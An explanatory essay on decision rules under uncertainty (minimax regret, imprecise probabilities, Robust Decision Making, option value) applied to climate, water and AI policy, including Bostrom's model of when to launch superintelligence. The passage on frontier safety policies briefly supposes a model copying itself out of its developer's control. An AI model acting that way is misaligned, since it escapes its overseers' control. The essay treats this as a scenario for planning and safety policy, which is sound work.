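Catastrophe can be almost certain even when regret is zero, as in the last row of the table, where the regulator has made the best available choice. The comparison also depends on the scale used to measure regret. Lowering the probability of catastrophe from 99.98% to 99.25% is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it makes survival dozens of times more likely. Gan notes that measuring regret by the underlying hazard, instead of by the probability of catastrophe, could change how the splits rank in such cases.

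The result also depends on whether customers can use the computing power that research frees up, which Gan varies separately instead of including it among the 13 scenarios. If they can't, minimax regret cuts capability research to 41%, gives 14% to safety and leaves customers with 45%. The largest regret is then 4.86 points, compared with 8.92 for the best split that leaves capability research unchanged. A regulator who didn't know whether customers could use the freed computing power would need a larger table that included both cases.

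### Cutting emissions when climate models disagree

Climate policy has a similar problem, because economists disagree about which models to use. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models by combining five projections of population, economic growth and emissions, two climate models, two sets of assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of the damage from warming. For each model, they calculated the path of emissions cuts with the highest expected welfare. They then tested each path in all 100 models, which gave a payoff table with 10,000 cells.

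The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions in 2050. About 80% of the paths take longer, and 30% don't get there until after 2100. Across the 100 models, peak warming under the minimax-regret path averages 2.2°C and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all 10,000 combinations, it averages 2.6°C and reaches as much as 5°C.

The rule favours fast cuts because emitting too much is a worse mistake than emitting too little. Compared with a path that emits about 500 billion tonnes of carbon less than the best path for the true model, one that emits 500 billion tonnes more than the best path has about four times the average regret and about fifteen times the maximum regret. The highest regrets come mainly from models in which warming does lasting harm to economic growth.

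Rennels and colleagues also calculated the path that maximises expected welfare when all 100 models are equally likely. This path reaches net-zero emissions nearly thirty years later than the minimax-regret path, and they take this as evidence that averaging across models leads to weaker policies.

Their path with the lowest average regret complicates this, because it also ends net emissions in 2050, and ranking options by average regret always gives the same order as ranking them by average payoff. In the running table, the best payoffs in the three scenarios average 73.3. An option's average regret is that figure minus its own average payoff, so Delay's is 73.3 − 61.7, or 11.7 after rounding, and Ban's is 73.3 − 40, or 33.3.

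So someone who used equal probabilities to choose among the 100 paths would also pick one that ends net emissions in 2050. Rennels and colleagues found the slower path in a separate search of all the permitted paths, and it was not among the 100. The thirty-year gap therefore arises at least partly because one path was chosen from a list and the other from all the permitted paths, so it does not measure the effect of aversion to regret. A fairer test would be to search all the permitted paths for the one with the smallest maximum regret.

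The result also depends on which models are included. The study has five estimates of climate damage but only two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, both based on the same earlier model. Rennels and colleagues say few suitable cost models were available. Minimax regret depends on the most extreme scenario on the list, so a model in which rapid cuts were ruinously expensive could raise the largest regret of the 2050 path, just as the models with lasting harm to growth raise the regret of the slower paths.

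## Choosing with ranges of probability and many simulated futures

Advisers who can't agree on exact probabilities may still agree on limits. They might all accept, for example, that the chance of Easy is between 20% and 70%. Expected value requires a more exact figure, while maximin and minimax regret ignore the limits. Decision theorists have rules that use such ranges. Policy analysts have a related method, Robust Decision Making, for problems with too many unknowns to fit in a small table.

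### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known argument that a vague probability can't always be treated as an exact one comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). Ellsberg imagined an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A player bets on the colour of one ball drawn from the urn.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
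| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most of the people Ellsberg asked bet on red when offered the first two bets and on black or yellow when offered the last two. Each time, they chose the bet whose odds they knew, which are one in three for red and two in three for black or yellow.

No exact probabilities fit both choices. Someone who maximises expected value and prefers betting on red to betting on black must think a red ball is more likely than a black one. But if they also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", they must think black is more likely than red. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle. The two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, so that payment should not affect which bet they prefer.

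Maximin and Hurwicz's rule don't explain the pattern either. Every bet has a worst payoff of $0 and a best payoff of $100, so both rules rank all four equally.

Ellsberg tried his bets on some of the leading decision theorists of the time. The economist Paul Samuelson chose as Savage's theory requires. The statistician Howard Raiffa tended to violate it and felt guilty. Savage himself violated it when Ellsberg tested him in 1958, and stood by his choices. Ellsberg concluded that reasonable people can break the theory's rules deliberately when the odds are what he called ambiguous. (He thought the minority who preferred the unknown odds were just as reasonable.)

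### The case for settling on one number

Raiffa replied by adding a coin toss to the bets. Suppose one player tosses a fair coin and bets on red if it lands heads and on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. These are the two bets most people like. A second player bets on black after heads and on "red or yellow" after tails, which are the two bets most people dislike. Whatever colour the ball is, each player has exactly a 50% chance of winning $100. Someone who prefers the first player's position therefore prefers one of two identical gambles. Ellsberg answered that the coin changes the problem, so a preference between the original bets need not carry over.

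The philosopher Adam Elga made a related argument about two bets offered one after the other. The first loses $10 if some event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees $5. But a person who puts the chance of the event anywhere between 10% and 80%, and judges each bet by its worst expected value, will turn down both, because the first could be worth as little as −$5 and the second as little as −$7.50. Elga concluded that probabilities should be exact. The philosopher Chandler doubts the principle behind this argument and shows that at least one theory of inexact probabilities, though not all, satisfies a slightly weaker version of it. A person who knows that both bets are coming can also secure the $5 by treating "take both" as a single plan, since the plan's value doesn't depend on the probability.

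Others defend a single number on practical grounds. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) quote the philosopher John Broome's advice on climate policy to keep to expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". They object that the best policy for a best guess may be a disaster under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't exclude. In the running example, a government whose best guess for Easy was 80% would choose Go, because Go would be worth 80 and Delay 78. If the right figure were 50%, Go would be worth 50 and Delay 67.5, so the government would have risked losing 17.5 points to gain two.

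### Three rules for a set of probabilities

The alternative is to calculate with every probability the advisers consider reasonable. Philosophers call a set of such probabilities *imprecise probabilities*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the idea's long history. Here P is the set, and EV_p(c) is the expected value of option c under a probability p in P. There are three main rules.

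The *worst-case expected value* rule, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put on a formal basis in 1989, applies maximin to expected values instead of payoffs:

choose c to maximise [the minimum over p in P of EV_p(c)]

*E-admissibility*, a rule associated with the philosopher Isaac Levi, keeps every option that is best under at least one probability in the set:

keep c if, for some p in P, EV_p(c) ≥ EV_p(d) for every option d

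*Maximality* keeps every option unless a single rival beats it under all the probabilities:

discard c if, for some option d, EV_p(d) > EV_p(c) for every p in P

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that all three rules reject an option if some rival has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. All three also give the same result as ordinary expected value when the set contains only one probability.

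Suppose the government's advisers put the probability of Easy, p, between 0.2 and 0.7 and split the remaining probability evenly between Workable and Hard. Delay scores 85 in Easy and an average of 50 across the other two, so its expected value is 85p + 50(1 − p), or 50 + 35p.

| Option | Expected value | p = 0.2 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 100p | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Delay | 50 + 35p | 57 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
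| Ban | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Delay has the highest expected value at every probability from 0.2 to 0.7, so all three rules select it, even though it dominates neither of the other options. The advisers can all recommend delay without agreeing on a probability.

The options need to be compared under the same probability, because their ranges can overlap even when one option is always better. Delay is worth between 57 and 74.5, and Go between 20 and 70, but Delay is worth more at every probability considered. Go reaches 70 only when p is 0.7, and Delay is then worth 74.5. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, calls the comparison of whole ranges "interval dominance" and notes that it is quicker to calculate than maximality but rules out fewer options.

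If one adviser insists on raising the upper limit to 0.9, E-admissibility and maximality keep Go as well as Delay and reject only Ban, because Go beats Delay whenever p is above 10/13, or about 77%. A government that uses worst-case expected value still chooses Delay, because Delay's lowest expected value is 57 and Go's is 20. The range from 0.2 to 0.9 includes 50% and 85%, the two values of p implied by Paul Christiano's estimates of the danger from AI, but not Yann LeCun's near-certainty that AI is safe.

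The even split between Workable and Hard is an assumption too. Let q be the chance that safety work succeeds if the technology is not already safe. Delay wins for every p between 0.2 and 0.7 as long as q is above 0.25, so the advisers need to agree only that safety work has a better than one-in-four chance. If they can't agree on that, and q could be anything from 0 to 1, E-admissibility and maximality keep all three options. Delay's lowest expected value drops to 33, and the worst-case expected value rule selects Ban.

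### When the three rules disagree

E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are two options, but they can differ when there are more. Troffaes shows this with a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. Four of the options in his example are enough to make the two rules differ.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Back heads | 4 | 0 |
| Back tails | 0 | 4 |
| Hedge | 3 | 2 |
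| Sure payment | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Worst-case expected value selects the sure payment, because the hedge's expected value could be as low as 2.28. But the sure payment is not E-admissible, because it is not the best option at any probability in the range. The hedge is better than the sure payment when the probability of heads is above 35%, and backing tails is better when that probability is below about 41%. Maximality still permits the sure payment, because neither alternative is better across the whole range.

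Troffaes thinks this may be a reason to prefer E-admissibility. Someone who backs tails with a probability of 20% and takes the hedge with a probability of 80% expects a payoff of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, which is better than 2.35. The argument depends on being able to mix options. A government may be unwilling to decide by lottery whether to deploy a dangerous technology, and then it has no mixture that beats the safe choice.

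Another advantage of E-admissibility and maximality is that they never bring back an option they had ruled out when better information narrows the range of probabilities. Worst-case expected value can, because it ranks each option by its expected value at the worst point in the range, and that point may change as the range narrows. But unlike the other two rules, it usually leaves the government with one option instead of a list.

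Mogensen and Thorstad criticise all three rules by picturing the set of probabilities as a committee. Under E-admissibility and maximality, one member with an unusual opinion can keep an option on the list against the wishes of everyone else, as the adviser who proposed 0.9 did for Go. Under worst-case expected value, each option is judged only by the member most pessimistic about it, so it gets no credit for doing much better than its rivals under moderate probabilities.

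Ellsberg's own rule is a compromise that gives some weight to a best guess. It uses a number ρ, between 0 and 1, for how confident the decision-maker is in that guess:

score(c) = ρ × (expected value of c at the best guess) + (1 − ρ) × (lowest expected value of c in the range)

Suppose the range for Easy is 0.2 to 0.9 and the best guess is 0.85. At the best guess, Go scores 85 and Delay scores 79.75. Under Ellsberg's rule, Go scores 20 + 65ρ and Delay scores 57 + 22.75ρ, so Go scores higher only if ρ is above about 0.88. The government would have to be very confident in its best guess to choose Go. The rule's weakness is that ρ is hard to set, and advisers who disagree about the probability of Easy will probably also disagree about how much confidence their guesses deserve.

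### Robust Decision Making

With three scenarios, an analyst can check every probability by hand, but real policies may depend on dozens of uncertain quantities, such as costs, growth rates and the behaviour of other countries. Researchers at RAND developed Robust Decision Making (RDM) for these larger problems around the turn of the millennium. Lempert (2025) explains in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that RDM uses computers to reach better decisions instead of better predictions. Traditional scenario planners write detailed stories about two or three futures, while analysts using RDM simulate thousands and look for a plan that does reasonably well in most of them.

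The US Bureau of Reclamation, for example, used RDM in a study of the Colorado River published in 2012. The Bureau manages the river with the seven US states that share it. The river supplies water and power to nearly 40 million people and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres. Demand is rising, and climate models give different projections of how much water the river will carry.

The analysts started with a candidate plan, to keep running the river as before, and measures of success. One was whether the upper states sent at least 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year downstream, averaged over ten years. (An acre-foot is the volume of water that covers an acre to a depth of one foot.) Another was whether the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, stayed above 1,000 feet in elevation.

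Next they ran the plan through 23,508 futures, made by combining 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules. Some of the flow sequences came from historical and prehistoric records and others from climate models. A computer model of the river and its 12 reservoirs simulated each future month by month from 2012 to 2060.

The plan failed in many of the simulated futures, so the analysts looked for what the failures had in common, using the same kind of search that Groves and Lempert applied to southern California's water supply. The lower states were in trouble when the river's long-run average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. This reduced thousands of failures to a condition that officials could understand and monitor. All the climate projections were at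 least 2°F warmer, and the dangerous ones had rainfall below 105% of the historical average, so even slightly more rain than in the past might not be enough.

The analysts then revised the plan by putting together four portfolios of measures such as desalination, reusing wastewater and conserving water on farms and in cities. One emphasised reliable supply and another the environment. A third included every measure in either of these, and a fourth included only the measures they shared. The shared measures are politically useful because people who care most about supply and those who care most about the environment can both support them.

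The measures would start in stages. RAND describes the typical result of these methods as an *adaptive plan*, with actions to take now, signposts to monitor and actions to take later if the signposts show they are needed. On the Colorado, the signposts were the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the river's flow over the previous five years. When these fell below set limits, called triggers, the simulated managers started the next measure on a list ordered by cost-effectiveness. In one simulated future, a trigger that started the measures earlier kept Lake Mead above 1,000 feet, while a later trigger did not.

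Finally, the analysts compared the revised plans for reliability and cost. The portfolio that included every measure had the greatest potential to prevent shortages. The analysts identified measures that officials would be unlikely to regret starting soon, but they did not calculate a single best plan, leaving officials to decide how much reliability was worth paying for.

Helgeson notes that such methods often have no clear decision rule, which puzzles decision theorists. RDM analysts commonly look for plans with low regret across most futures, but they let the decision-maker decide how low the regret must be.

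Analysts can also wait until the end to consider probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an RDM study from 2000 in which David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology and a combination of the two across 1,611 futures. They then mapped which policy was better depending on how likely climate change was to do great damage and how likely the economy was to depart from textbook assumptions about how technologies spread and get cheaper. The combination beat the tax alone when both probabilities were moderate or large. Like break-even probabilities, the map lets people who disagree about the odds see whether their disagreement affects the choice.

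There is little direct evidence that RDM leads to better long-term results. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the method is recent and that the decisions it supports play out over decades. So far, researchers have mostly studied how decision-makers use and perceive the tools. The case for RDM therefore rests mainly on the argument that plans built around one forecast fail when that forecast is wrong.

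### What researchers have done for AI

Nobody seems to have published an analysis of AI policy on the scale of the Colorado study. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends RDM as a way of thinking about AI and proposes an institution based on it, but does not simulate any futures.

Mengesha notes that AI companies already have adaptive plans of a sort. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published capability levels that trigger stricter safeguards. These triggers mostly govern what one company does with its own models, and they treat each type of danger separately. They don't cover cases such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself, so that nobody is sure how dangerous it is. In such a crisis, companies and governments might be discussing their responses for the first time.

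The proposed remedy is a "Scenario Response Registry". A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure would each file a plan for responding to them. Each plan would state the trigger, the action and the resources set aside for it. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met, which would give them a reason to carry out the later steps of their plans. But Mengesha also explains that companies might resist the registry because a published trigger limits their freedom and much of the benefit goes to others.

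In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should put less priority on winning or slowing a race than on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and keeping its long-term options open. This is an argument for robustness in the RDM sense. In *Infinite Potential*, also from RAND, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on ten exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts responded to the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Exercises like these can expose gaps in a plan that a computer model would miss, such as confusion about who is in charge. But ten exercises about one kind of crisis can't show how a policy would do across thousands of different futures.

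Gan's study of an AI developer's computing power is closer to RDM because it tests options in a model. The main obstacle to going further is that no accepted model connects a rule about AI training to the chance of a catastrophe. The Colorado analysts could be fairly sure what a given flow would do to Lake Mead because engineers understand how water moves between reservoirs. An analyst could still simulate an AI rule ten thousand times, but if every run used the same mistaken equation, the large number of runs would make the results seem more reliable than they were.

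### How the ranges and models affect the result

This problem also arises outside AI. RDM analysts avoid giving the futures probabilities, but they have to decide which futures to simulate and how many of each kind. Success in 90% of the simulations would mean a 90% chance of success only if the simulated futures were equally likely.

Mogensen and Thorstad trace this worry to the origins of the idea. In 1966 Martin Starr proposed choosing the option that is best under the largest share of the possible probabilities, and Lempert has cited Starr's rule as an inspiration for RDM. But Starr openly treated all the probabilities as equally likely. Measuring a plan by the share of futures in which it succeeds would similarly amount to using the equal-probability rule, with success scored as 1 and failure as 0.

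The running example shows how much this can matter. If one analyst gives Easy a probability between 0.2 and 0.9, Delay is best in about 81% of the range. If another expresses the same range as odds, from 1:4 to 9:1, Delay is best only when the odds are below 10:3, or in about 35% of the range. The two analysts agree about every payoff and both ends of the range, but get very different measures of how robust Delay is.

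Assumptions about how the unknowns are related also matter. Suppose a water plan fails only if rainfall is low and demand is high, and each happens in 10% of the simulated futures. If the analyst draws them independently, the plan fails in 1% of the futures. If demand is high whenever rainfall is low, it fails in 10%. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* compares four ways of choosing the futures to simulate for water users in the Colorado basin. It warns that the usual assumptions, that the unknowns are independent and evenly spread, can affect which unknowns seem most important and which policies seem most robust.

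The measure of success can also mislead. *Interactive and Multimetric Robustness Tradeoffs in the Colorado River Basin* examines policies for sharing shortages at Lake Mead. Earlier studies had chosen policies using performance targets fixed in advance and one type of robustness measure. Choosing this way led to severe shortages that the measure hadn't revealed. The researchers instead let users compare many measures and adjust the targets as they learned what the policies would do.

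This objection applies less to some results of an RDM analysis than to others. The share of futures in which a plan fails depends on how the analyst sampled them. The finding that the Colorado plan fails when average flow drops below 15 million acre-feet and a long drought follows does not depend on how many such futures are in the sample, as long as there are enough to find the pattern. That finding still depends on the river model. An analyst should therefore report the conditions under which a plan fails, instead of only a success rate, and let the decision-makers judge how likely those conditions are.

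### Cluelessness

A very wide range of probabilities can give the government no more guidance than having no probabilities. If its advisers allow every possible set of probabilities for Easy, Workable and Hard, then E-admissibility and maximality keep Go, Delay and Ban, while worst-case expected value becomes maximin, which selects Ban.

Some philosophers think this is the normal situation for anyone who cares about all the consequences of an action, including those in the distant future. In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves discussed the problem under the name *cluelessness*. She was not very worried about cases where the unknown effects are symmetrical. Helping someone across a road might, by a long chain of accidents, lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might not helping them, and there is no reason to think either more likely. She thought cases with real reasons on both sides were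 harder. For example, saving children from malaria may affect population growth for generations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad.

Anthony DiGiovanni applied this kind of reasoning to AI in a series of posts in 2025. *From Cluelessness to Clarity*, a reply to him, summarises his example of whether to pause AI development. A pause gives safety researchers and governments more time, but reckless developers might ignore it, and responsible ones might build up work that they release all at once when the pause ends. DiGiovanni concludes that people who want to do the most good impartially have no justified reason to prefer either pausing or continuing.

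The running example shows how easily this can happen. When the probability of Easy is between 0.2 and 0.7 and the remaining probability is split evenly, Delay always beats Go, but by only 4.5 points at 0.7. If the table omits a long-run effect that could favour Go by 5 points, Go can no longer be ruled out. The same is true of Ban if an omitted effect could favour it by more than 17 points.

*From Cluelessness to Clarity* replies that we should compare the worst cases and choose the option whose worst case is less bad. This helps someone deciding whether to take a medicine, if the worst result of taking it is a longer stay in hospital and the worst result of refusing it is death. But the paper concedes that it doesn't help with the pause, because both options could end with people using a dangerous AI system before anyone noticed the problem. The paper then suggests asking how far practical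 measures, such as testing or staged release, could improve each worst case. That is good advice for designing better options, but the result again depends on estimates of how well the measures would work, which people who are truly clueless don't have.

The rules fail to rank Delay and Go, which is different from finding them equally good, so it is slightly misleading for the reply to call the result a tie. If the two options were equally good, a small improvement to one would make it the better choice. But when the probability of Easy ranges from 0.2 to 0.9, Delay is 37 points better than Go at one end of the range and 8.5 points worse at the other, so adding a point to Go still leaves them unranked.

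A defender of exact probabilities can say that this shows what is wrong with ranges. People still have to choose, and someone who says that any option is permissible gives up the guidance a best guess would provide. But a best guess about effects centuries away may be close to arbitrary, and someone who guessed slightly differently would choose the opposite with equal confidence.

A better reply questions the width of the range. A range from 0 to 1 is not automatically more modest than a narrower one, because using it means treating all the evidence as worthless. An adviser who says that Easy could have a probability of 0.99 should have to explain why, just as one who says exactly 0.45 should. In the running example, advisers can choose Delay if they agree that the probability of Easy is between 20% and 70% and that safety work has a better than one-in-four chance. These are fairly weak claims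 that advisers with very different views might accept.

The decision-maker's responsibilities also matter. According to *From Cluelessness to Clarity*, DiGiovanni accepts that people can make justified decisions about local goals in familiar settings without knowing every possible outcome. He aims his argument at people who weigh all consequences for everyone, for all time. A government that has to protect its citizens over the next thirty years faces a narrower question, and its probability ranges may be narrow enough to rule out some options. But a transformative technology is not a familiar setting, and a government that also cares about distant generations can't ignore their interests just because they are harder to estimate.

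## Deciding when to act: waiting, learning and irreversible steps

In a payoff table, the government picks a row, the true scenario comes to light, and there are no further choices to make. In practice, a government can often wait a year, learn something and then choose. This plan can be better than every option in the original table, but waiting also has drawbacks, and some of them are permanent.

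### What it is worth to keep an option open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed how the prospect of learning changes an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher studied choices such as whether to develop wild land. An owner who clears an old forest can't bring it back, but one who preserves it this year can still clear it next year, after finding out more about what it is worth. Preserving the forest therefore has an extra benefit, which economists call *option value*. An owner who calculates expected values from today's estimates, and ignores that they will know more next year, will clear the forest too readily, even if they are neutral about risk.

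The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose the government thinks Easy has a probability of 80%, and Workable and Hard 10% each. If it can choose only once, Go is narrowly the best option. But suppose a one-year test would show whether the technology is already safe. Waiting ten years lowers the payoff in Easy by 15 points, so waiting one year lowers it by about 1.5. If the technology passes, the government deploys it. If it fails, the government carries on with Delay, and the test year counts as the first of the ten.

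| Plan | Easy | Workable | Hard | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go now | 100 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Delay for ten years | 85 | 80 | 20 | 78 |
| Test for a year, then Go or Delay | 98.5 | 80 | 20 | 88.8 |
| Wait a year, then Go regardless | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 78.8 |

Testing first is almost nine points better than Go. The last row shows the loss from waiting separately from the gain from learning. If the government waits a year and learns nothing, the value of Go falls from 80 to 78.8. Being able to respond to the test adds 10 points.

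Testing first can be worthwhile even if the test misses most unsafe technologies. If it passes every safe technology and a fraction f of the unsafe ones, testing first is worth 88.8 − 10f, which is better than Go if the test catches more than 12% of unsafe technologies. But the year is wasted if ministers would deploy the technology whatever the result.

Waiting has option value when deployment is hard to undo and a government that waits can still deploy later. Sometimes the second condition doesn't hold. A rival may deploy first, a pandemic may arrive that the technology would have stopped, or a temporary pause may become a permanent ban. If the year of testing has a probability x of ending in a permanent loss that scores 0, testing first is worth 88.8 × (1 − x). Go is then better if x is above about 10%.

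Waiting also has little value if people can learn about the technology only by using it. A small deployment may then be a better way to learn than a pause, as long as any failure would stay small.

### Forty years of life against 1,400

The most basic drawback of waiting is that people die in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), a philosopher who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, builds a series of models around this drawback in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He uses them to examine when to launch an AI far more capable than people, which he compares to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

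The payoff in the simplest model is the expected remaining years of life of people who are alive today. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, or about 0.07% a year. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

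(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success would bring only 20 extra years, for 60 in total, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

These are break-even probabilities like those for Go and Delay, and they depend heavily on the payoffs. The 1,400-year figure could be too low, since Bostrom leaves out more radical possibilities such as copying a mind into a computer. It could also be far too high if the treatments don't work or most people can't get them. Some readers objected that failure could have worse results than death. If a failed launch led to lasting servitude as bad as losing 1,400 years of good life, the limit would fall from 97% to about 49%.

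### How long to wait for more safety

The choice between launching now and never launching leaves out waiting, which is usually the more realistic alternative. In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe while people go on dying of other causes. The yearly death rate is m0 before the launch and m1 after a successful one. These are 1/40 and 1/1,400, or 0.025 and about 0.0007. The risk of catastrophe at time t is P(t), and it falls at a continuous rate r. (A fall of 20% a year means that r is −ln(0.8), or about 0.223.) The expected remaining years of life with a launch at time t are

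E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 × t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 × t) × (1 − P(t)) / m1

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of being alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1/m1 years that follow. To find the best time, we set the derivative to zero, which gives

m0 × (1 − P) / m1 = 1 + r × P / m1

The left side is the yearly cost of waiting, because a share m0 of people die who would have had a chance 1 − P of a very long life. The right side is the yearly benefit. Everyone else gets another year of ordinary life, and the launch becomes safer. Solving for P gives the level of risk at which to launch:

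P* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

If today's risk, p0, is at or below P*, launching at once is optimal in the model. Otherwise the optimal wait is ln(p0 / P*) / r years, which matches the date formula in Bostrom's first appendix. If safety research achieves nothing, r is zero and P* is 97%, as in the simpler model.

If the risk falls 20% a year, P*, the risk at which waiting stops helping, is 0.0243/0.248, or about 9.8%. A risk that starts at 50% takes about 7.3 years to fall that far. Another year of waiting would then lower it by only about 2 percentage points, while 2.5% of people would die during that year, each losing a 90% chance of a successful launch. Launching when the risk reaches P* raises life expectancy to about 1,060 years, from 700 for an immediate launch, though about one person in six dies before the launch.

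| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 9.8% | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The longest waits come at middling speeds. If research is very fast, the risk soon becomes small, and if it is very slow, more people die while waiting than the extra safety saves. (A reader who re-ran the model found a misprint in Bostrom's own table. With a 95% risk falling 1% a year, the wait should be 31.4 years instead of 14.3.)

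Advisers who disagree about today's risk could still agree on the level of risk at which to launch, even if they can't agree on a date. If risk falls 20% a year, an adviser who starts from 20% would wait 3.2 years and one who starts from 99% would wait 10.4, but both would launch at 9.8%. To apply such a rule, somebody would have to measure the risk and estimate how fast it was falling. Experts who can't agree on the risk today are unlikely to agree on when it has reached 9.8%.

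The best time to launch also differs between people. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 20% a year. By the same formula, someone with ten years left to live should want a launch after about two years, when the risk is 31%, while someone with sixty years left should prefer to wait nine years, until the risk is below 7%. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore favor launching sooner.

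### Discounting and quality of life

Bostrom then changes how the model values future years. A discount rate of 3% makes each year of life count about 3% less than the year before. This favours waiting, because most of the benefit of success lies centuries away while the years at risk from a failed launch are near. If life after success is also better than life now, each year of waiting postpones that improvement, which favours launching sooner. People may also value an extra decade less if they already expect to live for centuries, which would make them more cautious about risking the decades they have.

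*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these waits for an initial risk of 50%. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
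| Extra years have diminishing value | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

These choices about value hardly matter when safety research is fast, so advisers who are confident of rapid progress can mostly skip the argument about discount rates. When research is very slow, the choices switch the recommendation from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait and back again.

An extremely good future doesn't always justify an immediate launch. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling 20% a year, P*, the highest risk at which launching is better than waiting, can't rise above about 20%, however good that future is. If the risk starts at 50%, it is still best in the model to wait about four years, because a better future also means a greater loss if the launch fails.

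### Pausing once the system exists

Safety research probably won't proceed at a steady rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have built the system but not yet released it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their work. He expects the pace to slow again as they solve the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and risk falls 5% a year until then. Once it exists, risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. If today's risk is 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after building the system, which brings the risk down to about 20%. The best pause is about nine months if today's risk is 20%, and 5.7 years if today's risk is 99%.

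Bostrom also lets the decision-maker speed up the first stage. If the risk starts at 50%, the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is then to build the system immediately and still pause for 1.3 years before launch. The launch comes 3.7 years earlier than it otherwise would, at a risk of about 26%.

The recommended length of the pause depends heavily on the assumed schedule. Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur in the results, which are when he assumes progress slows. If rapid progress lasted three years instead, the best pause would probably be about three years. The general lesson, that a pause is most valuable when researchers are learning fastest, doesn't depend on these numbers. But speeding up the first stage is a gamble that the burst of progress will arrive and that developers will pause when they have a valuable product ready to sell.

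Another version of the model adds tests, which restore option value. The decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous the new system is and treats seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, the system takes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is then a policy that depends on the test results instead of a fixed launch date. For example, the decision-maker might launch early after several passes and wait longer after failures.

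Testing raises expected utility in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios, by between 0.06% and 3.6%. Its effect on launch timing and risk varies by scenario. In one, the average wait rises from 3.9 years to about 5 and the average risk falls from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, the wait falls from 6.3 years to 4.2 and the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%, because the tests allow some systems to launch much sooner. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to the weak tests he assumed.

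### Objections to Bostrom's model

On the forum LessWrong, many commenters objected that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive today. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that even those people want more than long, good lives for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world to continue. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that the moral assumption settles the answer in advance. In his view, if only the present generation matters and only AI can make its members live for centuries, enormous risks will naturally be worth taking in the model.

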